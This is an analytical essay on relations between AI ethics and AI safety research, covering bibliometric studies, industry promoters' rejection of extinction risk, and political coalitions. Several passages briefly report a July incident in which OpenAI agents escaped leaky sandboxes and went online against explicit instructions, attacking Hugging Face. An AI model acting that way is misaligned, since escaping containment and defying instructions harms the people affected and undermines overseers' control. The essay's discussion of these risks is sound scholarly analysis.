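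Kasirzadeh's hypothesis gives safety researchers a reason, in their own terms, to care about disinformation, surveillance and unemployment. It offers less to people who study harms that would never bring down a civilisation. She says that not all social risks have existential implications, and the wrongful arrest of one man because of faulty facial recognition almost certainly has none. An egalitarian thinks the arrest matters anyway, and won't want to have to link it to existential risk before anyone pays attention. Meanwhile, someone who expects a rogue superintelligence by 2030 will think we would be lucky to survive long enough to face a slow collapse in 2040.

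## How AI ethics and AI safety researchers work together or apart

Most AI ethics and AI safety researchers take no part in the public quarrel between hype critics and the existential-risk community. The fields only partly overlap with those groups, and much safety research is not about extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent that modifies its own code. The review probably undercounted work on extinction, because its search included few preprints and none of the web forums where much of that writing appears.

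Hype is also a minority interest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a larger study of both fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tagged 3,555 papers with up to three risks each. They tagged biased automated decisions 843 times and hype and overpromising 40 times. Data on these fields can therefore show how researchers treat one another, but not whether Marcus and Yudkowsky are allies.

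### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is one measure of whether two fields work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers published at twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. The venues included general machine learning and language technology conferences, and specialist meetings on ethics and security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

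The keywords also decided which field a paper belonged to:

score = safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

Papers with only safety keywords scored 1 and counted as safety papers (2,874), those with only ethics keywords scored 0 and counted as ethics papers (2,959), and the 609 with scores in between counted as mixed. Each author got a score in the same way, based on all their papers together.

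This sorting is crude. The safety list contains words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper about testing a hiring tool could easily be labeled mixed. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also wrongly flagged 41% of the papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The language model corrected most of these errors, and its results closely matched those of two human checkers. But it only filtered out irrelevant papers, and the keyword count still sorted the rest into ethics and safety.

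Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, 83.1% of co-authorship links are between people in the same field. Network researchers call the tendency to link with similar people homophily, and measure it as the share of links that stay inside a group.

A homophily figure means little unless we know the sizes of the groups. Suppose ten researchers have ten co-author links among them, and eight of the links are between researchers in the same field, which makes homophily 80%. If five of the ten work on safety and five on ethics, this is high, because only 20 of the 45 possible pairs are in the same field and random pairing would give about 44%. But if nine work on safety and one on ethics, 36 of the 45 pairs are in the same field, so random pairing would also give 80%.

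Roytburg and Miller therefore shuffled the field labels among the authors 1,000 times, keeping the real links, and recalculated the figure each time. They report that the real figure was far higher than chance would explain, but don't give the shuffled figure. It should be near 50%, because the fields are similar in size, with 1,233 of the repeat authors having written only about safety and 1,003 only about ethics.

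The separation is real, but comparing 83% with 50% exaggerates it, because part of the gap comes from the method. Authors are labelled by their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Someone who has written only about safety cannot have a co-author who has written only about ethics, since their joint paper would count towards both their scores. Shuffling the labels can't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers. Any link between the fields must therefore involve someone who has worked on both. Of the 4,564 repeat authors, 2,328 (51%) had a mixed record. Loose keywords probably account for some of these, but with this much overlap, two closed communities seem unlikely.

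Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the fields is fragile because 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, though their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. An author connects two researchers by having written with both of them, and longer chains of co-authors connect others. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between ethics and safety researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of them. The finding therefore shows very little about ethics and safety in particular, since a few prolific people connect almost everybody in networks like this one, however the researchers are grouped.

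Another of their tests has a similar problem, since some of the apparent distance between the fields exists because AI ethics is itself scattered. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the figure is 23.6% for two safety researchers and only 15.0% for two ethics researchers, so ethics researchers are harder to connect to each other than to safety researchers.

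### Four ways of treating the other field

Co-authorship data don't show what researchers write about each other, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers. The safety papers came from peer-reviewed venues and from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers, including Anthropic and Yudkowsky's institute. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The integration score measures how far the paper brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Each score counts as high if it is 3 or 4 and low otherwise, which gives four modes.

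| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Works within its own field and at most mentions the other | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Puts both fields' concerns side by side without discussing the other field's arguments | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
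| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the differences and looks for common problems or solutions | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Attacks the other field's assumptions or priorities | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

One paper coexisted with safety research without taking up its concerns. It ran a public deliberation on how a language model should behave and used the result to train one. Prunkl and Whittlestone tried to bridge the two fields, warning that dividing AI's risks into near-term and long-term "risks causing confusion and fuelling conflict". A paper from the ethics side confronted the safety field, calling fear of losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns" and arguing that a machine has to work before it can work too well. A paper from the safety side confronted the ethics field, rejecting the project of building machines that reason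 morally and asking for machines that are "inherently stable and safe".

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring can't distinguish refusal from a lack of any reason to engage. The model that scored the papers was told to give the lowest engagement score to a paper that shared a topic with the other field but did not discuss that field's positions. Someone who has found a better way to handle noisy medical images has no particular reason to mention AI ethics. There is also no figure for how often neighbouring fields in, say, medicine discuss each other, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual. The scores do show that papers in each field rarely discuss the other's positions, and three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers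 never refer to the other field.

In the two communities' published research, fewer than one paper in a hundred confronts the other side, and about a hundred times as many don't mention it. Scott Aaronson's remark that the communities "despise each other", which Häggström thought partly true, is therefore a poor description of that research. It may be more accurate for talks and social media. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study posts on social media or on forums such as LessWrong, where people are ruder than they can be in peer-reviewed papers.

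The little hostility there is comes mainly from ethics papers. The shares in the table amount to 26 ethics papers and six safety papers that confront the other field, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers confront it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. Häggström had the same impression from his own reading. Safety papers are also about twice as likely as ethics papers to bridge the fields or combine their concerns, so the difference in hostility doesn't just reflect less engagement overall. But the count covers only papers, so it would miss any hostility that safety researchers express on forums.

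The confronting papers also discuss hype most often. About 31% of them address misleading claims about what AI can do or how safe it is, compared with 10% of bridging papers and 6% of coexisting ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that much of the dispute concerns how capable AI can be rather than each field's moral values. The reply to the pause letter by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors fits this conclusion, since it attacked the letter's picture of AI before anything else. However, the finding rests on ten papers, and a language model did the coding without an independent human check.

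### How far to trust the sorting

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's sorting into modes by scoring 272 papers themselves: all 172 that it had at first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random papers that it had labeled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement, the same as if two judges agreed on 74% of papers when chance alone would make them agree on half. It was 0.38 for integration, so the model's scores often differed from theirs.

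They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. They rely on these figures when they call the agreement substantial, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's, so the earlier, lower figures are the better guide to how reliable the scores are.

A sample of 100 is also small for a set of more than 3,000 disengaged papers. If the model had misclassified just 2% of them, the rare modes would gain 67 papers on top of the 163 already there. Such errors would hardly change the finding that most papers are disengaged, but could change the comparison between bridging and confrontation.

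Both studies begin by dividing research into ethics and safety, which Bristow and colleagues call a false binary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that they assume this division for convenience. They also left out self-described "sociotechnical AI safety" work, which brings social science into safety research, because they found it unclear what the term covers. They describe this work as a natural candidate for bridging the two fields, so leaving it out probably makes the fields look further apart than they are.

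### Problems that both fields study

AI ethics and AI safety papers can address the same problem without mentioning each other. To find such overlaps, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks and remedies in each field, labelled every paper by hand from its title and abstract, and looked for papers in one field that matched the other field's list.

| Shared problem | How ethics researchers tend to approach it | How safety researchers tend to approach it |
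|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Can people affected by an automated decision understand it and act on the explanation? | What happens inside the model, and can anyone monitor or control it? |
| Evaluation | Do tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do tests reveal poor performance, misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Misuse | Impersonation with deepfakes, unethical commands and, more recently, ways around a model's safeguards | Ways around safeguards, and tampering with openly released models |
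| Whose values a system follows | Whose preferences should count, and how do cultures differ? | How can a system learn people's preferences from their feedback or behaviour? |
| Governance | Who is accountable and liable? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
| Training data | Where did the data come from, and is any of it illegal or abusive? | What does the model memorise, and how well does it cope with new cases? |
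| Changing conditions | Does the system stay fair when the data change? | Does it keep working when the data change? |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field or the other. Ethics researchers study racial disparities, facial recognition, software that manages workers, the unequal burden of environmental damage, and what people can do when an automated decision goes against them. Safety researchers study hidden backdoors in models, agents that collude or improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

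AI ethics and AI safety researchers come closest together on the question of values. Suppose a company asks 100 people to rate a chatbot's answers, and 60 prefer one style of answer while 40 find it offensive. A safety researcher will want to know whether the chatbot has learned what the raters prefer or only how to get high ratings. An ethics researcher will want to know who chose the raters and why the 60 should win. Each needs the other's answer, because a chatbot that accurately learns the preferences of a badly chosen group is no better than one that misreads a fairly chosen group.

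About a third of both bridging and confronting papers deal with moral reasoning or with learning from human preferences, compared with about a tenth of disengaged papers. The fields therefore cooperate and clash on the same subject. Even here cooperation is rare, with bridging papers making up roughly one in twenty of all the papers on moral reasoning, compared with one in sixty for the whole collection. Many papers about values still ignore ethics, and the other field's irrelevance can't explain this as it can for a paper on noisy images.

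AI ethics and AI safety researchers rarely engage with each other on technical robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs. A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with it, but none of the bridging or confronting papers do.

### The case for joint work

The best reason for AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together is that one field's fix can undo the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for making language models less toxic can bias their predictions against marginalised groups. Other researchers have proved that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A team that measures only toxicity or only robustness will not notice the harm to fairness or privacy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want systematic studies of how such safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

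They propose joint work in four other areas. The first is the reliability of tests, since researchers on both sides complain in almost the same terms that benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. The second is the open release of models, where safety researchers worry about misuse and ethics researchers about who controls AI and who can afford it. The third is the behaviour of many AI systems together, because systems that are safe separately may share a flaw and fail at the same moment. Only six of the papers that engage with or combine the two fields discuss this. The fourth is public oversight of companies that are racing each other. A third of the safety papers that bridge the fields call for measures such as independent audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics discusses oversight. The proposals also include building on Kasirzadeh's idea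 of accumulative risk to study algorithmic bias and loss of control together.

Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would require a model to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly. They also suggest conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both sides. Ethics researchers could use safety researchers' methods for inspecting the inside of models when they audit software, they add, and safety researchers could borrow methods for involving the public when they decide which values a system should follow.

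Roytburg and Miller believe the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings the two fields together. Technical researchers, social scientists and governance specialists gave similar risk ratings to four scenarios, including human extinction and biased decisions. Yet the technical researchers worked across disciplines less than the others did. People who attend a joint conference are probably more inclined to agree than colleagues who don't, so this is weak evidence about the fields as a whole.

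The interviews suggest why researchers in one field might neglect the other without disliking it. Studying many of the harms that worry ethics researchers requires research with real people, which is slow and expensive. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. After losing a grant, another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and AGI planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

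### The case for keeping them separate

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging through work on shared problems, but leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should come together. Separate fields can follow independent lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis could water down both. Confrontation can also be useful because it can expose whose evidence a field treats as authoritative and how money affects the debate. Critics may find it harder to expose these things if they have to share a grant with the people they criticise.

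The safety side has a complaint too, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Engineers object that a demand for "justice" or "inclusivity" does not tell them what to change in a model. Ethics researchers can reply that some harms have no engineering fix, and that the right change may be to not use the software. In a joint project, ethics researchers would be under pressure to recommend only what an engineer can build.

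Unequal resources make it harder for the two fields to work together. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at the joint conference "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempt to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". If the fields merged now, the richer one would probably decide which questions mattered. Bo and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a few human participants to a technical study to make it look better grounded than it is. Requiring every safety paper to include some ethics would encourage the same behaviour.

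These objections count heavily against a merger but much less against joint work on particular problems. A specialist in facial recognition has little to add to a paper on backdoors, and neither field loses anything if the two never collaborate. Toxicity filters are different, because the people who build them and the people who study discrimination are already changing the same software, so far mostly without reading each other's work.

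## When the industry's promoters also reject existential risk

Venture capitalists, a Turing Award winner and advisers to President Trump say, as hype critics do, that extinction warnings serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them want AI built faster. Promoters are the third side of the debate, and they share the hype critics' conclusion about extinction but agree with them on very little else.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

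Marc Andreessen made the promoters' case in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He called it a "category error" to expect AI to decide to kill us, because evolution did not give it a drive to survive. He also complained that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis.

Andreessen used an economists' story about the American ban on alcohol to explain why the fear had spread anyway. Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink ruined lives, while bootleggers supported it because they could profit from selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and free, open models.

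The claim about survival resembles Richard Seymour's comparison with a thermostat and has the same weakness. The story about bootleggers also applies to Andreessen, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and stands to gain from light regulation.

Marc Andreessen disagreed with the hype critics about present harms. He saw campaigns against hate speech and misinformation as a route to censorship, expected AI to raise wages, and thought existing laws could deal with criminals who used it. He therefore wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, partly to beat China. In July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz backed Trump's campaign, saying they would support any candidate who favoured "little tech", their name for start-ups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) argues that they really wanted access and power.

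### LeCun against the chief executives

Yann LeCun is harder to place. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language fool us into thinking they are smart. Emily Bender might have said the same, but LeCun thinks another method can succeed where language models fail. Constantin reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026) that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. He therefore has a financial interest in language models being limited, although he was pointing out their limits before he founded the company.

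In October, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he doesn't worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He wasn't troubled by the July attack on Hugging Face either, which he blamed on "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test agents. His claim that OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" is hard to reconcile with Leigh Phillips's account, in which the agents went online against explicit instructions.

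LeCun has a stronger case when he calls such incidents preventable, since a better sandbox would presumably have held those agents. But Forlini notes that a safety researcher at OpenAI had also blamed poor cybersecurity that week, and saw it as a main reason why AI might do "great harm to the world". The diagnosis is reassuring only if companies will improve their security faster than agents improve at getting past it.

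His view of the companies' motives is close to the hype critics' but not the same. In May, he made almost exactly their marketing charge while disputing Dario Amodei's forecasts of job losses. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that he said chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". But he told Forlini that warnings of extinction were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because they terrify the public and hurt the industry.

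LeCun thinks Amodei gains in a different way. In November he wrote on X that Amodei had spent years "hyping the dangers" so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. Anthropic says it never sought a ban, according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*. LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can monitor its use or take it back. This is true whatever Amodei's motives were. LeCun compared the position to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, which is a reasonable way to argue that spreading knowledge does a lot of good. The comparison is less useful for judging risk, because a printed book, unlike an AI model, cannot break into a computer.

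LeCun seems to care about openness for its own sake. When the American government blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June, he condemned the decision, even though the ban hurt a company he regularly attacks. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

### The White House in September 2026

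On Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of several rivals agreed. Trump responded the next day while travelling in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put up guardrails", but said "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*).

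On Monday he went much further in six posts on his Truth Social network. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him calling himself "the Hoax Buster". He said the hoax was that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", and ranked it above the investigation into his links with Russia and the "Global Warming Scam". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused opponents of AI and data centres of a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that the United States could not afford to lose to China.

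None of these posts explains why AI could not escape human control. Trump's argument about China concerns the downsides of slowing down. Serious downsides can be a reason to accept a danger, but they aren't evidence that the danger is imaginary.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, offered more of an explanation for the alarm. He describes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his co-hosts suggested the panic was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon has said he acted on his own.

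The Pentagon targeted effective altruism. One of its accounts posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September, and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) gives two reasons for the hostility besides China: AI shares were holding up the stock market, and attacking an unpopular movement was a way to discredit public anxiety before it led to laws.

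Trump and Sacks contradict each other on the companies' motives. Trump asked why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks's theory depends on regulation helping the firms by holding back open-source rivals. Trump's question is a good one for anyone who believes the warnings are a commercial plot, including hype critics, but he did not consider the obvious answer that some executives are frightened.

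The administration's actions have also been less dismissive than its posts. In October a government body called the Super Intelligence Force met for the first time. It commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control", and assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The report commits nobody to act on it, but commissioning it suggests that the administration isn't sure AI will stay under control.

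### The same charge for different reasons

| Question | Andreessen and the White House | LeCun | Hype critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the warnings? | Big companies that want protection from rivals; for Trump, China | Amodei, who wants to keep control of AI | OpenAI and Anthropic, which look more powerful and help write their own rules |
| Does AI work? | Yes, and whoever leads in it will lead the world | It spreads knowledge, but language models will never match human intelligence | Less well than its sellers say; for some critics, hardly at all |
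| Is it doing serious harm now? | Mostly no | Accidents happen because companies are careless, and they can prevent them | Yes, and this is the main complaint |
| Should governments regulate it? | As little as possible | For safety, but without restricting open models | Yes, starting with products already in use |

Only the first row has accusations against the companies in all three columns, and even these conflict over how the companies profit. If LeCun is right that extinction warnings are terrible marketing, much of the case made by Brian Merchant and Paris Marx fails.

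The groups differ most sharply in the second row. Many hype critics reject extinction risk because they think the technology is weak, whereas Trump rejects it while expecting the technology to be immensely strong. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September he mocked the warnings again and promised to speed up work on "super intelligence". A hype critic would call that promise hype, while someone who fears extinction would think Trump understood how powerful AI may become but not why that is dangerous.

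### Who was posting

In an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, published on 25 September, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the attacks on AI safety. With the help of AI tools, he searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that promoted the idea of a manufactured panic. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another connected AI safety with the "woke left", a third criticised the evaluator METR, and a fourth held that existing liability law could replace regulation. All nine were old, and all spiked straight after Coxon resigned.

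Johnston found that a network of accounts with ties to the White House, the industry and its political operatives produced or amplified much of this. He names the White House itself, Andreessen Horowitz, *All-In*, the advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Alliance for the Future, a group that does not disclose its donors. Other frequent posters had no known connection to the industry. A few of them, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about safety as industry hype.

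Johnston is a party to this dispute because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that presses AI companies to take safety more seriously, and the accounts he studied were attacking people like him. He acknowledges that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

His method shows that accounts with industry ties pushed these arguments hard, but it cannot show that anyone coordinated them. Thousands of people post about the same news on the same day without being told to, and a post as widely read as Coxon's would produce a spike in almost any opinion about AI. Johnston also chose the accounts because they were promoting the story, so they are a poor sample of everyone who doubted Coxon. Keyword searches also miss sarcastic posts that avoid the expected words, and they can catch posts that quote an attack in order to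 rebut it.

The people he accuses make nearly the same accusation in reverse. Sacks had already claimed that the safety groups were running a coordinated campaign. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, argued this at more length in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He writes that Coxon belonged to an organised movement before working at either company, and that the movement helped him time and spread his warning, though he also thinks Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". Even if both accusations are right and two organised groups were campaigning that month, that is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

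The industry's political funding is also hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI is using fear of extinction to win regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, provided the initial funding for Leading the Future, which exists to discourage AI regulation. If the theory were true, Brockman would have been funding opposition to his own company's plan.

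### Pinker's separate objection

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, rejects the risk of extinction, but he neither sells AI nor mainly complains that companies oversell it. In his Quillette essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), he argues against Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker refused Alexander's challenge to a public debate with money at stake, explaining that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. His subtitle separates "AI safety" from "AI doom", a distinction the White House ignores in its attacks.

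Pinker had been sceptical since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not bring a wish to dominate. He also found the stories of catastrophe self-defeating, because they assume that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it.

The first argument counters the fear of a machine that wants power for its own sake, but not the fear of one that gathers power to achieve another goal. The second looked more convincing in 2018 than it does after the attack on Hugging Face, when agents escaped the test their engineers were running. Pinker could reply that the damage was limited and that engineers learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft. That is probably right for failures that people survive.

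He begins the essay with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away. But the passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against the scenario's timetable, but people will have to judge the ending on its own merits.

### Who is helping whom

Hype critics who repeat that extinction warnings are a corporate trick may be helping promoters they despise. The administration wants people to dismiss the warnings before Congress acts on them, and the claim sounds less partisan when writers on the left make it too. Stewartson's posts and Andreessen Horowitz's would lead a casual reader to the same belief.

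The hype critics answer that they want regulation and the promoters don't. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes this argument through a lighthearted comparison with drones. Aviation experts spent years on the tedious work of making rules for drones, because drones can hit passenger jets and fall on people. Greenwood imagines a country that skipped this work and instead paid bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. On this view, AI needs experts who will do the same tedious work, and extinction researchers are in their way.

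That answer is fair for anyone who reads the whole essay, but a slogan such as "AI doom is marketing" leaves out the demand for rules, so promoters can use it unchanged. They would find it much harder to borrow Dave Karpf's criticism of Amodei, because he attacks the company's proposals for being weaker than law. So far the slogan does not seem to have persuaded many people. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% of the American electorate thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". That result is unwelcome to both hype critics and promoters, though a majority can be wrong about what executives believe.

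Hype critics counter that the existential-risk community tells politicians AI may soon be more powerful than anything else on earth, and that a politician who believes this may decide to get it first. As Trump put it, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The founding of OpenAI as a rival to Google is a precedent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would answer that Trump has left out half of their argument, which is that the winner of the race dies too. This reply is clear, but it commits them to opposing Anthropic as firmly as they oppose Trump, and not everyone who fears extinction goes that far. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and wants "humanists" to take the lead instead.

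Trump probably did not need the existential-risk community to persuade him that AI is powerful. Basu writes that Trump was attracted to AI by a race with China, data centres and power plants, technology tycoons competing for his attention and a booming stock market. Most of that came from promoters. The community's warnings may have added to his belief in AI's power, but they also gave voters a reason to want limits on it, which the promoters' advertising would never have done.

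## Where they have campaigned together and where they have not

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Lawfare, 2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner argue that industry lobbyists gain when hype critics and the existential-risk community attack each other. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Toner is a former OpenAI board member. They argue that "doomers" and "ethicists" agree with each other, and with the public, that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation. But they say the feud between the two camps has prevented a united front, while the companies oppose practical controls whatever the reason for them. A venture capitalist's manifesto popular in Silicon Valley listed existential risk, tech ethics and social responsibility together under the heading "The Enemy". At the time, members of Congress had introduced dozens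 of AI bills, and most had made no progress.

Arnold and Toner list policies that each side could support for its own reasons. They want agencies to hire people who understand AI, and governments to fund better ways of measuring what it can do. Outside auditors would check the companies, perhaps under a public body like the one that oversees the auditors of listed American firms. A government office would record and investigate AI incidents, as is already done for aviation. Developers would disclose training data and test results, and the law would make clear who is liable for harm. The joint essay that the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor published in November 2025 includes several of the same demands.

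Some hype critics think an alliance would serve the industry's interests. Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong*, from Paris Marx's newsletter, uses the senator as its example. In December 2025 Sanders became the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on new data centres, which the essay supports. But he later released a nine-minute video of himself questioning Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which agreed with him, and wrote that AI will almost certainly be the most transformational technology in history. The essay argues that believing the companies' forecasts leads to the wrong policies. Sanders wants a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies so that the public shares the wealth, whereas the essay argues for dealing with deepfakes and with chatbots that isolate people or coach them towards suicide.

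The essay's description of chatbots as "autocomplete on steroids" is less convincing after a year of new mathematics, but its point about priorities doesn't depend on that description. A tax on shares raises a lot of money only if the shares keep their value, whereas a law against deepfakes is useful even if the industry is a bubble. The essay still backs Sanders's moratorium while rejecting his reasons for it, which is all that Arnold and Toner ask for.

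### Defending state laws

The widest coalition so far opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, which promoters' allies in Congress put into a large budget bill in 2025. The promoters wanted one national framework for AI. According to Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide to AI politics, the moratorium's opponents included Sanders and Elizabeth Warren as well as Steve Bannon and the Republicans Marjorie Taylor Greene, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul. More than 290 state lawmakers also opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The promoters tried again through the annual defence bill and failed.

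Hype critics could defend state laws on products already in use, and people who feared extinction could defend state bills on the most powerful models, without the two groups agreeing on what such laws were for. Sometimes one bill interested both. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set safety requirements for the largest models, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed it, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, a research group that is among the industry's sharpest critics. When New York considered a similar bill, she told CalMatters' *Fearing AI will take their jobs, California workers plan a long battle* that she planned to pay more attention to state legislatures.

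The victory was incomplete. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, as the data scientist Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) explain in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*. The same month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote her state's bill using language that large technology companies favoured, according to reporting that The Nation (2025) cites.

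The 99 to 1 vote counts against part of Arnold and Toner's argument, because the lobbyists lost even though the two groups had not settled their differences. But the coalition only kept Congress from taking power away from the states. It did not win the federal regulation that Arnold and Toner wanted.

### From a statement to a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Bannon and Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. A short preamble listed concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to extinction,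 so people could sign for different reasons. The statement offered hype critics less, because it made no demands about products already on sale, and people who think superintelligence is a fantasy have little to gain from banning it.

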